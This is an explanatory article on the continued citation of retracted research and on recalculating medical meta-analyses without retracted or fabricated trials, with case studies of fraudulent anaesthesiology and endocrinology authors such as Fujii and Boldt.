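Helmar Bornemann-Cimenti and colleagues counted 274 citations of 20 papers by the anaesthetist Scott Reuben between 2009 and 2014. Retraction Watch's *Half of anesthesiology fraudster's papers continue to be cited years after retractions* (2015) reported that annual citations fell sharply over those years, but so did the share that mentioned the retraction. Szilagyi, Schittek and colleagues extended the follow-up to ten years in *Citation of retracted research*. They found 420 citations of Reuben's work between 2009 and 2019, according to the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP. Of these, 360 were to retracted papers, and most did not indicate that the papers were no longer valid.

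Critical citations disappeared altogether in the case of Stephen Breuning, an American psychologist who fabricated research on drug treatment for people with intellectual disabilities. *How long does it take for the scientific literature to purge itself* (2010) traced citations of his work from 1989 onwards, with two raters judging their tone. Citations up to 2000 were a mix of critical and approving, but those from 2001 to 2006 were all approving. The last appeared 24 years after the article it cited was retracted. The numbers were small, but Breuning's case and Reuben's suggest that scientists who remember a scandal eventually stop writing about it, while others who never heard of it continue to use the papers.

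Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Ten of its authors withdrew that interpretation in 2004, and the journal retracted the whole paper in 2010. In *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al*, Suelzer, Deal and colleagues (2019) read 1,153 works that cited the paper, with two people judging each one independently. They found that 838 (72.7%) cited it negatively and 94 (8.2%) affirmatively. About half of the affirmative works appeared before 2004, and Wakefield wrote or co-wrote 15 of the 94.

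Citing works have also become more likely to mention the retraction, and 54 of the 61 published in 2018 did so. *A qualitative and quantitative analysis of open citations to retracted articles* (Heibi and Peroni, 2020) found the same upward trend in a different citation database. It also found that many authors, especially after 2010, mentioned Wakefield's paper in general discussion without going into its medical details. The paper has become a standard example of bad science, and people who write about vaccine refusal can hardly avoid citing it.

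The number of citations alone would be misleading here. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, count 642 citations of the paper in the 12 years before its full retraction and 867 in the 12 years after, and take this as a sign of how little a retraction can achieve. They also report that Scite, a website that classifies citations, labelled only eight of all the citations as "contrasting". But Suelzer's team had read the citations and found 838 that disputed, corrected or criticised the paper. Scite's category may be narrower than theirs, but the difference is a good reason to distrust conclusions about the tone of citations unless someone has read them.

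### Does retraction itself reduce citation?

Most papers are cited less and less after their first few years. A fall in citations after a retraction may therefore be partly due to the paper's age, so researchers need to estimate how many citations it would have received had it not been retracted.

Tracing studies usually compare retracted papers with similar unretracted ones. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues compared retracted biomedical articles with neighbouring articles in the same journals. Citations fell by 50% in the first year after retraction and by 72% by the tenth, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Citation Needed* (2012).

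In a larger comparison, Kühberger and colleagues matched over 3,000 retracted papers from PubMed with randomly chosen papers from the same journal and year, and counted citations for up to five years before and after the retraction.

| Average citations per year | Before retraction | After retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 4.85 | 1.93 |
| Matched controls, same years | 3.88 | 4.73 |

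The study's main estimate is that citations to the retracted papers fell by about 60%, from 4.85 to 1.93. Citations to the control papers rose by about 20% over the same period. If citations to the retracted papers would otherwise have grown at that rate too, the loss is about two thirds.

Fairhurst, Torgerson and Mott (2018), in *Assessing the impact of retraction on the citation of randomized controlled trial reports*, used a method called an interrupted time series. They added up the citations of 218 retracted trials month by month, for two years before and two years after the retraction. The trend before it served as a forecast of what would have happened without it. The model has the form

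log(expected citations in month t) = a + bt + cR + d(R × t)

where t is the month counted from the retraction and R is 0 before it and 1 after it. The coefficient b is the existing trend, c measures any sudden change at the retraction, and d measures any change in the trend afterwards.

Citations dropped by 22.9% at retraction (95% confidence interval 4.0% to 38.2%) and then by a further 1.9% a month compared with the forecast. A matched group of unretracted trials showed no significant change. The team put the total reduction after one year at 45.7%, which equals the initial drop plus twelve monthly reductions. But the effects in this kind of model should be multiplied, which gives about 39%.

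The average combines two groups of trials with very different results. Of the 218 trials, 154 were by Yoshitaka Fujii or Joachim Boldt, two anaesthetists whose mass retractions received wide press coverage. Fairhurst and colleagues analysed these separately and found that citations fell by 48.2% immediately after retraction and then stayed on that lower course. Citations of the other 64 trials did not drop significantly at retraction, but declined gradually by 1.8% a month relative to the forecast, or about 20% after a year.

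### The 2026 Asemi study

Hugo Studd, Alison Avenell, Andrew Grey and Mark Bolland studied 172 papers on clinical trials by Zatollah Asemi, a nutrition researcher at Kashan University of Medical Sciences in Iran. In 2019 the team had reported all 172 to the journals, alleging unethical conduct, irregular data and results that didn't match the study design. Journals have since retracted 23 of the papers, attached expressions of concern to 38 and published some other notice on 41. The remaining 70 have no notice.

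Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don't change citation rates, new study finds* (2026) reports on a study that found little evidence that any type of notice, including retraction, had a meaningful effect on citations. Citations of papers with and without notices rose steadily, peaked between 45 and 65 months after publication and then declined at a similar rate.

The notices appeared five years after publication on average, just when citations were peaking anyway. Someone who looked only at the flagged papers could easily have mistaken the later decline in citations for an effect of the notices.

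Ageing can also hide a real effect. Kühberger and colleagues looked separately at papers retracted within two years of publication. These papers' citations rose after retraction, from 0.62 to 1.53 a year, but those of the matched controls rose from 0.57 to 5.09, so the retracted papers ended up with 70% fewer citations than comparable papers. *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, a review of 887 retracted articles on small RNA molecules, found that about 30% were cited more often after retraction than before. The same caution applies here, because a paper retracted soon after publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand.

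Ageing can't explain the whole disagreement, because Kühberger's and Fairhurst's teams both used controls, though these may not have been perfect. Retracted papers in Kühberger's sample had about 25% more citations than their controls before the retraction, and papers that attract unusual attention may lose it faster whether or not they are retracted, which would exaggerate the effect of retraction. The Asemi team also had control articles, but it compared types of notice only among papers by one author. Scientists who had heard about the concerns might have avoided all of his papers, flagged or not, which would hide part of the effect.

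Publicity probably accounts for more of the difference. Fujii's and Boldt's trials lost nearly half their citations at once, and readers may have been responding to the news coverage as much as to the retraction notices. Citations of Stapel's articles began to fall before the journals retracted them, which Morís Fernández and Vadillo attribute to the media attention. Asemi, by contrast, is probably unknown to most scientists outside his field. A few authors with many retractions can also dominate a sample. *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* found that six people account for a fifth of all retracted trials.

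The Asemi team told Retraction Watch that by the time the notices came, the trials were probably so well established in the literature and in databases that authors kept citing them. Late notices may well do less good, but lateness alone doesn't distinguish this study from the others. The median delay was also about five and a half years among all 387 retracted trials that Fairhurst and colleagues identified. In Kühberger's sample, citations of papers retracted more than two years after publication still fell from 5.46 a year to 2.15, while citations of their controls hardly changed.

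Researchers may also have missed the notices. Bolland and his colleagues wrote in a comment below the Retraction Watch article that Springer Nature and Thieme had posted many of their notices only on the articles' web pages. Databases had not indexed those notices, so people who found the papers that way would have seen no warning. This helps explain why the weaker notices had no effect. It is a less convincing explanation for the 23 retractions, though a moderate fall in citations would be hard to detect with so few papers.

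The results are closer together if Fujii's and Boldt's trials are left out. For the other 64 trials in Fairhurst's sample, the confidence interval on the monthly decline implies a loss of between about 2% and 34% after a year. The lower end is hard to distinguish from the Asemi result. Kühberger's 60% remains much higher, but it comes from papers of every kind, many retracted soon after publication.

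Schneider, who now directs the Information Quality Lab at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Retraction Watch that she was not convinced the Asemi result could be generalised, although she called it valuable and sobering. The researchers who reported it replied that the trials had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. In their later comment, they said people should treat the result as general until someone presents evidence that it isn't.

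The number of journals does make it unlikely that one editor's poor labelling produced the result. But the papers all share one author and one field, and the scandal may have been less widely known than others. Fairhurst's and Kühberger's results also provide the kind of evidence the Asemi study asks for, because retracted papers in both samples lost citations that their controls kept. The Asemi study is better read as a warning that a late notice on a little-known author's paper may change almost nothing.

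### Why authors cite retracted papers

Chemistry World's *Citing withdrawn studies can lead to the persistence of discredited findings* calls it puzzling that researchers continue to cite retracted papers, and the reasons are not entirely clear. Some citations are deliberate. Hsiao and Schneider found that in the 722 sentences where authors acknowledged a retraction, the most common purposes were to describe related work and to give an example of problematic science. Far more authors didn't mention the retraction, and the most obvious explanation is that they didn't know about it. The psychologist Zwaan (2014) put this explanation first in *The Undead Findings are Among Us*, after reviewing a manuscript that cited several of Stapel's retracted papers. He told the journal about the retractions, but a reviewer who didn't recognise Stapel's name might not have noticed them.

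Authors can miss a retraction because they never open the retracted paper. Budd told Quartz (*Researchers keep citing these retracted papers*) that some may be copying the reference from other research that cites it. The citing paper's reference list was correct when it was written, but nobody updates it after the retraction. A single influential review can therefore pass the same retracted reference to many later authors.

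Other authors did read the paper, but before it was retracted. A PDF saved on a computer doesn't change when the journal adds a label to its website. Suelzer and colleagues explain that the warning can also get lost in reference managers, the programs researchers use to store the details of papers and generate reference lists. Web of Science adds "Retracted Article" to the title of a retracted paper, and the words stay in the record when a researcher downloads it. PubMed displays a prominent banner but doesn't change the title, so the downloaded record shows the retraction only in the field for publication type. The reference manager Zotero now alerts users when a paper in their library is retracted, but in 2019 not all of its competitors did.

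Scientists from other fields may be especially likely to miss a retraction, since they don't attend the conferences where people discuss the case. Woo and Walsh (2024), in *On the shoulders of fallen giants*, tested this on 2,123 retracted articles and 94,871 papers that cited them. Between 38% and 44% of the citations came after the retraction. Woo and Walsh used a language-processing program to estimate how much the citing and cited papers differed in subject, and found that later citations came more often from distant fields. The pattern was much stronger for retracted articles in prestigious journals.

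They think that authors who need support for a point outside their expertise look for a paper on the right subject in a respected journal and cite it without studying it closely. Specialists would be less likely to do this. The evidence is indirect, since nobody observed the authors choosing their references, but it fits Hsiao and Schneider's finding that most citations of retracted papers appear in introductions and discussions.

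Some authors may know about a retraction and still believe the result. Bar-Ilan and Halevi examined citations of a 2010 Alzheimer's study in *Cell*, which its authors had retracted because of irregular images while insisting that the conclusions held. Citations of it in 2015 and 2016 were mostly positive. They also examined citations of a review of ways to measure chemical damage in cells, which the journal had retracted within a year because its author had copied sentences from someone else's paper. All 11 recent citations they could read were positive, and none of the citing authors also cited the paper the sentences came from. These authors may have credited the wrong person without repeating anything false.

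Woo and Walsh doubt that more visible labels will do much about authors who cite papers they haven't read, and think institutional changes may work better. Journals could, for example, check reference lists before publication. Morís Fernández and Vadillo argue that this would be fairly easy because software can already identify retracted papers.

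## Meta-analyses recalculated without the retracted studies

Researchers can test a retracted paper's influence more directly with meta-analyses than with citations. Most meta-analyses list the individual results they pooled, so other researchers can remove the retracted trial, repeat the calculation and compare the two answers. Three teams have done this across many medical subjects, and they appear to disagree about how much difference it makes.

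### Pooling with and without a fabricated trial

The weighted average introduced earlier, which gives a trial with standard error s the weight w = 1/s², is called the inverse-variance method. Cochrane's *Introduction to meta-analysis* describes it as straightforward and general. (Cochrane is an international network that produces systematic reviews of medical treatments.) The pooled effect has a standard error of 1/√(Σw), and its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Researchers pool the logarithms of risk ratios, because on a log scale a halving and a doubling of the risk are equally far from 0, which represents no difference. They then convert the result back into a risk ratio.

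Suppose two genuine trials of a drug each find a log risk ratio of 0.10, or about 11% more deaths among treated patients. A fabricated trial reports −0.40, about a third fewer deaths. All three have a standard error of 0.10, so each gets a weight of 100. The pooled log risk ratio is (0.10 + 0.10 − 0.40)/3 = −0.067, with a standard error of 1/√300 = 0.058. That gives a risk ratio of 0.94 (95% CI 0.84 to 1.05). Without the fabricated trial, the pooled log risk ratio is 0.10 and its standard error is 1/√200 = 0.071, which gives a risk ratio of 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27). The drug now looks slightly harmful instead of slightly helpful, though neither result is statistically significant because both intervals include 1.

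The size of the shift depends on how much weight the trial had and how far its result was from the others:

effect with the trial − effect without it = (trial's share of the total weight) × (trial's result − effect without it)

In the example, the shift is ⅓ × (−0.40 − 0.10) = −0.167. With ten honest trials instead of two, the fabricated trial would have an eleventh of the weight and the shift would be only −0.045. The risk ratio would be 1.06 (0.995 to 1.12) with the fabricated trial and 1.11 (1.04 to 1.18) without it. The direction of the effect would be the same, and the corrected estimate would lie inside the original confidence interval. But only the corrected result would be statistically significant, so including the fabricated trial would hide evidence of harm. Whether the fraud "changed the result" depends on which of these measures a researcher chooses.

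### The VITALITY study

VITALITY, Xu and colleagues' study of 1,330 retracted trials, is by far the most extensive recalculation. The team took the trials from the Retraction Watch database, a public list of retracted papers, and searched their 82,398 citations in Google Scholar and Scopus for reviews that had pooled any of them. They found 847 such reviews, which contained 4,095 suitable meta-analyses. Two independent groups of trained student volunteers copied out the data.

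Before removing the retracted trials, three methodologists tried to reproduce each published result from the original data with the original settings. They normally accepted a match only if the effect and both ends of its confidence interval agreed to within 0.01. They succeeded with 3,902 meta-analyses and failed with 193, often because the reviews had reported their data or methods incompletely. This ensured that any later difference came from removing the retracted trials, not from a change of method. The team then deleted those trials and ran each calculation again.

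| Change after removing the retracted trials | Meta-analyses | Adjusted share (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect changed direction | 392 | 8.4% (6.8% to 10.1%) |
| Result gained or lost statistical significance | 692 | 16.0% (14.2% to 17.9%) |
| Either of these | 866 | 20.6% (18.5% to 22.8%) |
| Both of these | 218 | 3.9% (2.5% to 5.2%) |
| Size of the effect changed by more than 50% | 659 | 15.7% (13.5% to 17.9%) |

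The shares are a little lower than the counts divided by 3,902 because Xu and colleagues adjusted for clustering, which occurs when one trial or one review contributes to many meta-analyses.

In 205 of the original 4,095 meta-analyses, journals had retracted every trial, so removing them left nothing to pool. Xu and colleagues treated this as a special case of a change in both direction and significance. One of their examples of a badly affected result is a comparison of the anti-nausea drug droperidol with a placebo, which lost all eight trials reporting on dizziness. If they counted all 205 cases this way, most of the 218 meta-analyses that changed in both direction and significance had lost all their evidence, and far fewer had a clear conclusion replaced by its opposite. Losing all the evidence is serious, but it leaves doctors with an open question and does not prove that the earlier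 advice was wrong.

Meta-analyses rarely lost all their trials. The median meta-analysis contained one retracted trial, which made up a sixth of its trials. The results of smaller meta-analyses were more likely to change, as the formula predicts. Even after Xu and colleagues excluded the meta-analyses with no trials left, the odds of a change in direction were 2.63 times as high with 10 studies as with 20 or more (95% CI 1.29 to 5.38).

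Results about a treatment's harms changed direction more often than results about its benefits (11.6% against 8.0%). Harms are usually rarer and fewer trials report them, so their pooled estimates are less precise. The size of the effect changed by more than 50% about twice as often for outcomes measured on a scale, such as blood pressure, as for yes-or-no outcomes, such as death (22.5% against 11.0%). Part of that gap may be arithmetic, because a trivial shift can double an average difference that is close to zero.

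All these figures describe meta-analyses that contained a retracted trial, but most meta-analyses contain none. *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews* (2025) found that about 0.15% of 200,000 systematic reviews had used a retracted article from a paper mill, a business that produces fake papers for sale. The figure excludes retracted papers from other sources and paper-mill articles that have not been retracted, so the share of reviews that used any retracted or paper-mill article is at least this high.

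### How many reviews and guidelines per trial

Xu and colleagues summarise the spread of retracted trials as roughly three reviews per trial and three guidelines per affected review. Their counts give somewhat lower averages of 2.7 reviews per trial (847 reviews, 312 trials) and 2.3 guideline documents per review (157 documents, 68 reviews).

The average of 2.7 reviews per trial covers only the 312 trials that at least one review had pooled. None of the reviews the team found included the other 1,018, and the average over all 1,330 trials is about 0.6. Both averages are rough because one review can contain several retracted trials.

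The guideline average comes from an even more selective sample. Xu and colleagues looked for guidelines only where removing the retracted trials had substantially changed a result, which left 218 meta-analyses in 68 reviews. They found 157 documents that used these reviews, including 89 clinical guidelines in the narrow sense and 42 consensus statements. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply three by three and get nine guidelines per retracted trial.

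A guideline can also cite an affected review without giving bad advice. Na He and two colleagues made this point in The BMJ's *All rapid responses*, a collection of readers' letters about the study, noting that guideline panels also consider how certain the evidence is, what else is known and what patients want. One of VITALITY's own examples supports them. A 2014 guideline on nausea after surgery cited a review comparing droperidol with another anti-nausea drug, granisetron. Removing the retracted trials cut the evidence on nausea from 19 trials to 3 and changed the risk ratio from 1.36 to 0.94, but the guideline had not used that result.

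The same guideline did rely on such reviews for a broader claim. It described the safety of anti-nausea drugs as well established, partly because of "their summary in valid meta-analyses", and it cited the review whose dizziness result had no trials left once the retracted studies were removed. To find out whether the 157 documents gave wrong advice, someone would have to trace the evidence for each recommendation.

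### Two smaller recalculations

For *Inclusion of Retracted Studies in Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Interventions*, Graña Possamai, Cabanac and colleagues (2025) searched only 25 leading medical journals. They found 61 reviews from January 2013 to April 2024 that had pooled at least one retracted study, according to Prescrire International's *Retracted articles continue to do harm* (2026). Journals had already corrected or retracted 11 of them. The researchers recalculated 166 meta-analyses from the other 50, and 36 of those reviews were from Cochrane.

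CRESS, the French research centre where part of the team works, reports that 96% of the recalculated effects stayed inside the original confidence intervals and 11% of the results gained or lost significance. The effect changed by at least 10% in 42% of cases and by at least 50% in 19%. The last two percentages seem to refer to a smaller group. Prescrire International gives the counts as 27 and 12 and says they concern the reviews' primary outcomes, which implies a total of about 64 meta-analyses, not 166.

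The French team also checked the reviews' abstracts, which are often all that a busy doctor reads. Without the retracted studies, the findings in seven of the 50 abstracts (14%) would have had a meaningfully different clinical interpretation. With so few reviews, the estimate is imprecise, but it is closer to what a doctor needs to know than the number of results that crossed a significance threshold.

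Fanelli, Wong and Moher (2021), in *What difference might retractions make?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. To estimate how far retracted studies had distorted scientific knowledge, they took 229 meta-analyses published between 2013 and 2016 that cited a retracted study, and recalculated the 50 that had included one in their pooled results and reported usable data. On average, the effect with the retracted study was 98.6% of the effect without it (95% CI 91.7% to 106%), and 48 of the 50 recalculated effects lay inside the original confidence interval.

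The average ratio was near 100%, but individual ratios ranged from 48% to 270%. Including a study retracted because of its data, methods or results made the pooled effect about 7% larger on average, while including one retracted for another reason, such as plagiarism, made it about 9% smaller. The overestimate in the data-related group would be expected if people who fabricate or manipulate data usually want a positive result. However, each group contained only 25 meta-analyses, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant once Fanelli and colleagues removed two extreme values.

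### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team measured. Fanelli's team emphasised the average change and whether the corrected effect stayed inside the old interval. Xu's team counted changes in direction, significance and size. The French study used measures from both, and its results agree fairly well with the other two. It matches Fanelli's figure of 96% of corrected effects staying inside the old interval. It found changed significance in 11% of cases and large changes in size in 19%, not far from VITALITY's 16% for each. As in the example with ten honest trials, the same recalculation can look harmless on one measure and important on another.

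Staying inside the original interval is also an easy test to pass. Many meta-analyses use a random-effects model, which, as Cochrane explains, allows the true effect to differ from study to study. A trial that contradicts the others increases the estimated variation between studies, which widens the interval. With the common DerSimonian–Laird method, the interval for the three trials in the first example grows from 0.84–1.05 to 0.67–1.30, and the corrected estimate of 1.11 falls well inside it. If the three standard errors stay equal, no fabricated result, however extreme, could put the corrected estimate outside an interval calculated this way.

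A change in the pooled estimate can matter to patients even if the new estimate falls within the original confidence interval. Cochrane's *Guidance document to accompany flowchart*, written for authors who discover a retracted study in their review, warns that absolute effects may change substantially. Suppose removing a retracted study moves a drug's risk ratio for stroke from 0.80 (0.68 to 0.94) to 0.90, and 100 in every 1,000 untreated patients have a stroke. The estimated number of strokes prevented per 1,000 patients falls from 20 to 10. Doctors would have to treat 100 people instead of 50 to prevent one stroke, and might no longer think the benefit justifies the side effects. Cochrane sets no numerical threshold for a meaningful change and asks authors to judge each case.

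The samples differ too. Fanelli and colleagues took one meta-analysis from each paper, and 49 of the 50 contained only one retracted study. They couldn't have included a meta-analysis that had no studies left after the retracted ones were removed, because there would be no corrected effect to divide by. VITALITY covered every eligible outcome in each review. About 600 of its meta-analyses had two or more retracted trials, and one had 37, so it included subjects in which a single fabricator had supplied much of the evidence. The French team left out the 11 reviews that journals had already corrected or retracted, and those reviews may have been among the worst affected.

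The three sets of results are therefore compatible. A typical retracted study moves a pooled effect only modestly, but a substantial minority of meta-analyses change in a way that could affect a reader's conclusion. VITALITY gives the better estimate of that minority's size because its sample is much larger, although its count of reversals probably includes many meta-analyses that had no trials left once the retracted ones were removed.

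### Dependence is not falsehood

A comparison in VITALITY is evidence against treating these percentages as a measure of how much fraud has distorted medicine. Xu and colleagues separated the trials that journals had retracted because of data problems from those retracted for other reasons, whose numbers may have been sound.

| Change after removal | Retractions with data problems | Retractions for other reasons |
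|---|---|---|
| Direction | 8.5% | 8.0% |
| Significance | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| Size, by more than 50% | 16.7% | 15.7% |

Removing retracted trials with no known data problem changed the results about as often. The right-hand column may contain a copying error, because its figures and confidence intervals are identical to those the paper gives for outcomes measuring benefit, a different and much larger group of meta-analyses. The overall results and the left-hand column together imply about 8%, 17% and 13% for the other retractions. This estimate is rough because the adjusted shares don't combine exactly, but by this estimate the two groups are still similar for direction and significance.

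The formula for pooling trials uses each trial's result and standard error, but doesn't account for whether the data are real. An honest trial retracted for lack of ethical approval therefore shifts the average as far as a fabricated trial with the same numbers. Recalculating a meta-analysis without a retracted study shows how much the analysis depended on that study, but not how false the study was.

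Some changes would occur whichever trial a researcher removed. Three sound trials that each found a log risk ratio of −0.12 with a standard error of 0.10 would together give a risk ratio of 0.89 (0.79 to 0.99), which is statistically significant. Removing any one of them would leave the risk ratio at 0.89 but widen the interval to 0.77 to 1.02, so the result would no longer be significant. Ben Mol, whose team has flagged about 1,000 problematic papers on women's health, wrote in The BMJ that VITALITY's 16% might be expected simply because there were fewer trials. He found the changes in direction and size more worrying.

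Other work confirms that significance is fragile even without fraud. *Evaluating the properties of the fragility index of meta-analyses* calculated how many participants would need a different outcome for a pooled result to lose its significance. In 22% of significant meta-analyses, one participant was enough. Removing sound trials of similar weight from the same meta-analyses could show how much of VITALITY's 16% is ordinary fragility, but neither Xu's nor Fanelli's team made that comparison.

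The recalculated result isn't always more accurate, either. Jonathan Livingstone-Banks, a researcher at the University of Oxford, gives the example of a paper retracted because its authors had no permission to use the data. If a meta-analysis included a trial like that, the original pooled effect may be closer to the truth. In Gavi's *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines*, he cites Cochrane research that concluded that excluding every retracted study could bias results by leaving out relevant data.

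If a fabricated trial reports the result everyone expects and agrees with the genuine trials, removing it leaves the pooled effect where it was and only widens the confidence interval. The fraud would then seem to have done little harm, but until the recalculation readers had been more confident than the real evidence allowed.

These studies also cannot correct for fabricated trials that journals have not retracted. Mol considers those a much bigger problem than the retracted ones, and cites estimates that 25% to 40% of randomised trials are too untrustworthy to pool. Alison Avenell and her colleagues gave Asemi's trials as an example in another letter to The BMJ. Journals had retracted 22 of the 157 that Web of Science covers. Reviews, guidelines and consensus statements had cited those 22 trials 289 times and the other 135 trials 1,989 times.

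### Reviews that appeared after the retraction

Many authors could have avoided pooling a retracted trial, because 324 of VITALITY's 847 reviews (38%) came out after a journal had retracted at least one of the trials they included. Graña Possamai's team found the same in 13 of 50 reviews (26%) from leading journals.

In *The impact of retracted randomised controlled trials on systematic reviews*, Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2022) found 86 reviews and guidelines that had used an already retracted trial as evidence, 77 of them without any caution. Some review authors may have finished their work just before the retraction, but the median gap between the retraction and the new publication was 871 days, almost two and a half years, and only a quarter of the gaps were shorter than about a year. A later version of the study raised the number without caution to 127, according to Gavi.

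Fanelli and colleagues found 156 meta-analyses that cited a study retracted at least a year earlier, long enough for authors to have noticed. Of these, 74 mentioned the study only as background, 33 pooled its data, and 7 more probably did. Only 21 explicitly excluded it because of the retraction. Another 21 excluded it for unrelated reasons, such as missing information or data that overlapped with another study, so ordinary quality checks kept the retracted study out of about as many meta-analyses as awareness of the retraction did.

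Occasionally, a review's authors know that it includes a retracted trial. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* describes a Cochrane review of ways to prevent falls among older people living at home. A reviewer told the authors that one of their trials had been retracted. They kept it, replying that it was not central to their conclusions and that removing it might introduce discrepancies into a large and stable review. They also declined to repeat the analysis without the trial, which would have shown whether it affected their conclusions.

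## When one fabricator supplied much of the evidence on a medical question

Most of the meta-analyses in VITALITY contained a single retracted trial among several others. But prolific fabricators tend to keep to a narrow subject, such as drugs for nausea or preventing broken hips, so their trials end up in the same reviews and appear to confirm one another. An average over all retractions mixes these reviews with many that lost one minor trial, so it understates how badly fraud can distort the evidence on a particular question.

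### Six authors and a fifth of the retracted trials

In *Retracted Randomized Clinical Trials From Superretractors and Top-Cited Scientists With Multiple Retractions* (April 2026), Chunwei Lyu and colleagues report that six of the 30 researchers with the most retractions co-authored 290 of VITALITY's 1,330 retracted trials, or 22%.

| Researcher | Field | Retracted trials | All retracted papers |
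|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshitaka Fujii | Anaesthesiology | 121 | 172 |
| Joachim Boldt | Anaesthesiology | 119 | 221 |
| Yuhji Saitoh | Anaesthesiology | 44 | 56 |
| Yoshihiro Sato | Endocrinology and metabolism | 30 | 124 |
| Jun Iwamoto | Endocrinology and metabolism | 24 | 91 |
| Hironobu Ueshima | Anaesthesiology | 4 | 124 |

The trial counts for each author add up to more than 290 because 52 trials had more than one of these authors. Iwamoto, for example, often wrote with Sato.

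Journals took a median of 14 years to retract the six authors' trials, compared with 16 months for the rest, so reviewers had far longer to pool them. The 22% probably overestimates these authors' share of all fraudulent trials. Lyu and colleagues point out that investigators have examined nearly everything the most notorious authors published, while nobody has checked most other researchers' work.

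Clustering matters because false trials shift a pooled effect in proportion to their share of the weight. If all trials have equal weight, a fabricator who supplied five sixths of them would move the result five times as far as one who supplied one sixth with the same false finding. The median share in VITALITY was one sixth.

Reviewers often repeat a meta-analysis leaving out one trial at a time, to see whether any single trial is responsible for the result. This check doesn't work when one author invented many of the trials. If 16 of 19 are fabricated, removing any one of those leaves 15 others that support the same conclusion.

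The next table shows four cases. The figures are risk ratios with 95% confidence intervals, except for vitamin K, where they are odds ratios. Odds ratios are close to risk ratios when the outcome is rare.

| Author and question | Suspect trials | With them | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fujii: nausea with droperidol compared with granisetron | 16 of 19 | 1.36 (1.05 to 1.77) | 0.94 (0.67 to 1.33) |
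| Boldt: deaths with starch infusions compared with other fluids | 7 of 35 | 1.07 (1.00 to 1.14) | 1.09 (1.02 to 1.17) |
| Poldermans: deaths when patients start beta-blockers before surgery | 2 of 11 | About 1.21 (0.96 to 1.51) | 1.27 (1.01 to 1.60) |
| Sato: broken hips with vitamin K | 3 | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.30 (0.05 to 1.74) |

### Fujii and the anti-nausea drugs

Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, published dozens of trials of drugs that prevent nausea and vomiting after surgery. Many of them tested granisetron, then an expensive patented drug. The 2006 Cochrane review *Drugs for preventing postoperative nausea and vomiting*, by John Carlisle and a colleague, covered 737 studies with 103,237 participants. But it answered hundreds of separate questions, and Fujii had supplied most of the evidence on some of them, including the comparison of droperidol with granisetron that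 Xu and colleagues recalculated.

Carlisle, an English anaesthetist, compared Fujii's trials with everyone else's in *A meta-analysis of prevention of postoperative nausea and vomiting* (2012). Fujii had reported 28 of the 44 trials that tested granisetron against a placebo or similar control for nausea. The risk ratio was 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) in his trials and 0.64 (0.54 to 0.77) in the other 16. In Fujii's trials, then, granisetron prevented nausea in about 60 of every 100 patients who would otherwise have had it, compared with 36 in the others. The drug does work, but other evidence supports the lower estimates of its benefit. For vomiting, the trials not by Fujii gave a risk ratio of 0.44, and a much larger comparison of anti-nausea drugs later put it at 0.45.

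Some apparent facts about granisetron came only from Fujii's trials. In his trials, the drug worked better when combined with another anti-nausea drug, but other researchers' trials showed no such benefit from any combination. About one in five of his patients who felt sick or vomited after granisetron then received a further drug, compared with half in the other trials.

Fujii's results also agreed with each other too well. Reviewers measure disagreement between trials with a statistic called I², the percentage of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. For granisetron's effect on nausea, I² was 66% among other authors' trials and 0% among Fujii's. Such consistency normally makes readers more confident in the results. Even more strangely, Fujii reported exactly the same rate of side effects in the treated and control groups in 128 of 159 comparisons, while other authors did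 so in 12 of 102.

Researchers could discover all this without a confession or an inquiry. Peter Kranke and colleagues published a letter on Fujii's implausibly tidy data in 2000, and in 2001 they calculated granisetron's effect without his trials. Reviewers still included his trials in pooled analyses for another decade.

The harm to patients was mostly unnecessary nausea, and hospitals may also have overspent. In Britain in 2009, according to Carlisle, a dose of granisetron cost £11.46 and a dose of metoclopramide, an older drug, cost £0.56. He suggests that hospitals could save a lot if the two drugs are equally effective, but his analysis still favoured granisetron after he excluded Fujii's trials, so the extra spending bought some benefit.

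Removing Fujii's work made little difference where he had supplied only a small part of the evidence. *Systematic review on the recurrence of postoperative nausea and vomiting* (2006) took account of the doubts about him by testing the effect of dropping his one trial, which had 20 patients. The estimate of how often the symptoms returned within a day rose from 84% to 86%.

### Boldt and starch infusions

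Joachim Boldt, a German anaesthetist, studied hydroxyethyl starch, which doctors infuse to restore a patient's blood volume. His publications made up much of the research in its favour. Other researchers suspected that the starch damaged the kidneys and might increase deaths.

*Association of hydroxyethyl starch administration with mortality and acute kidney injury* (Zarychanski, Abou-Setta and colleagues, 2013) pooled trials in critically ill patients with and without seven trials by Boldt. Starch already looked slightly harmful with his trials included, and removing them raised the estimate from 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients to 15. The change was small, but it moved the lower end of the risk ratio's confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.02, which made the increase in deaths statistically significant. The remaining trials also showed 27% more kidney failure with starch.

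The estimate moved so little because Boldt's trials were small. They made up a fifth of the trials that reported deaths but contained only 590 of the 10,880 patients. According to *Starch Wars*, a history of the European restrictions on starch, two large trials appeared in 2012, with 798 and 7,000 patients. A year or two earlier, Boldt's share of the evidence would have been much larger. An earlier review by Zarychanski and others, *Renal outcomes and mortality following hydroxyethyl starch resuscitation of critically ill patients*, included seven studies by Boldt. After a journal retracted one of his papers, editors added a warning to the review's title, asking readers to interpret it "with extreme caution" until the team published a new analysis.

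Boldt's fraudulent trials made the evidence on hydroxyethyl starch look more divided than it was, and MDedge's *Hydroxyethyl starch riskier in acute fluid resuscitation* reported that several treatment guidelines had included starch. But his fraud did not create a false consensus. In CRD's *Hydroxyethyl starch more harm than good*, reviewers at the University of York listed critical reviews going back to 1998.

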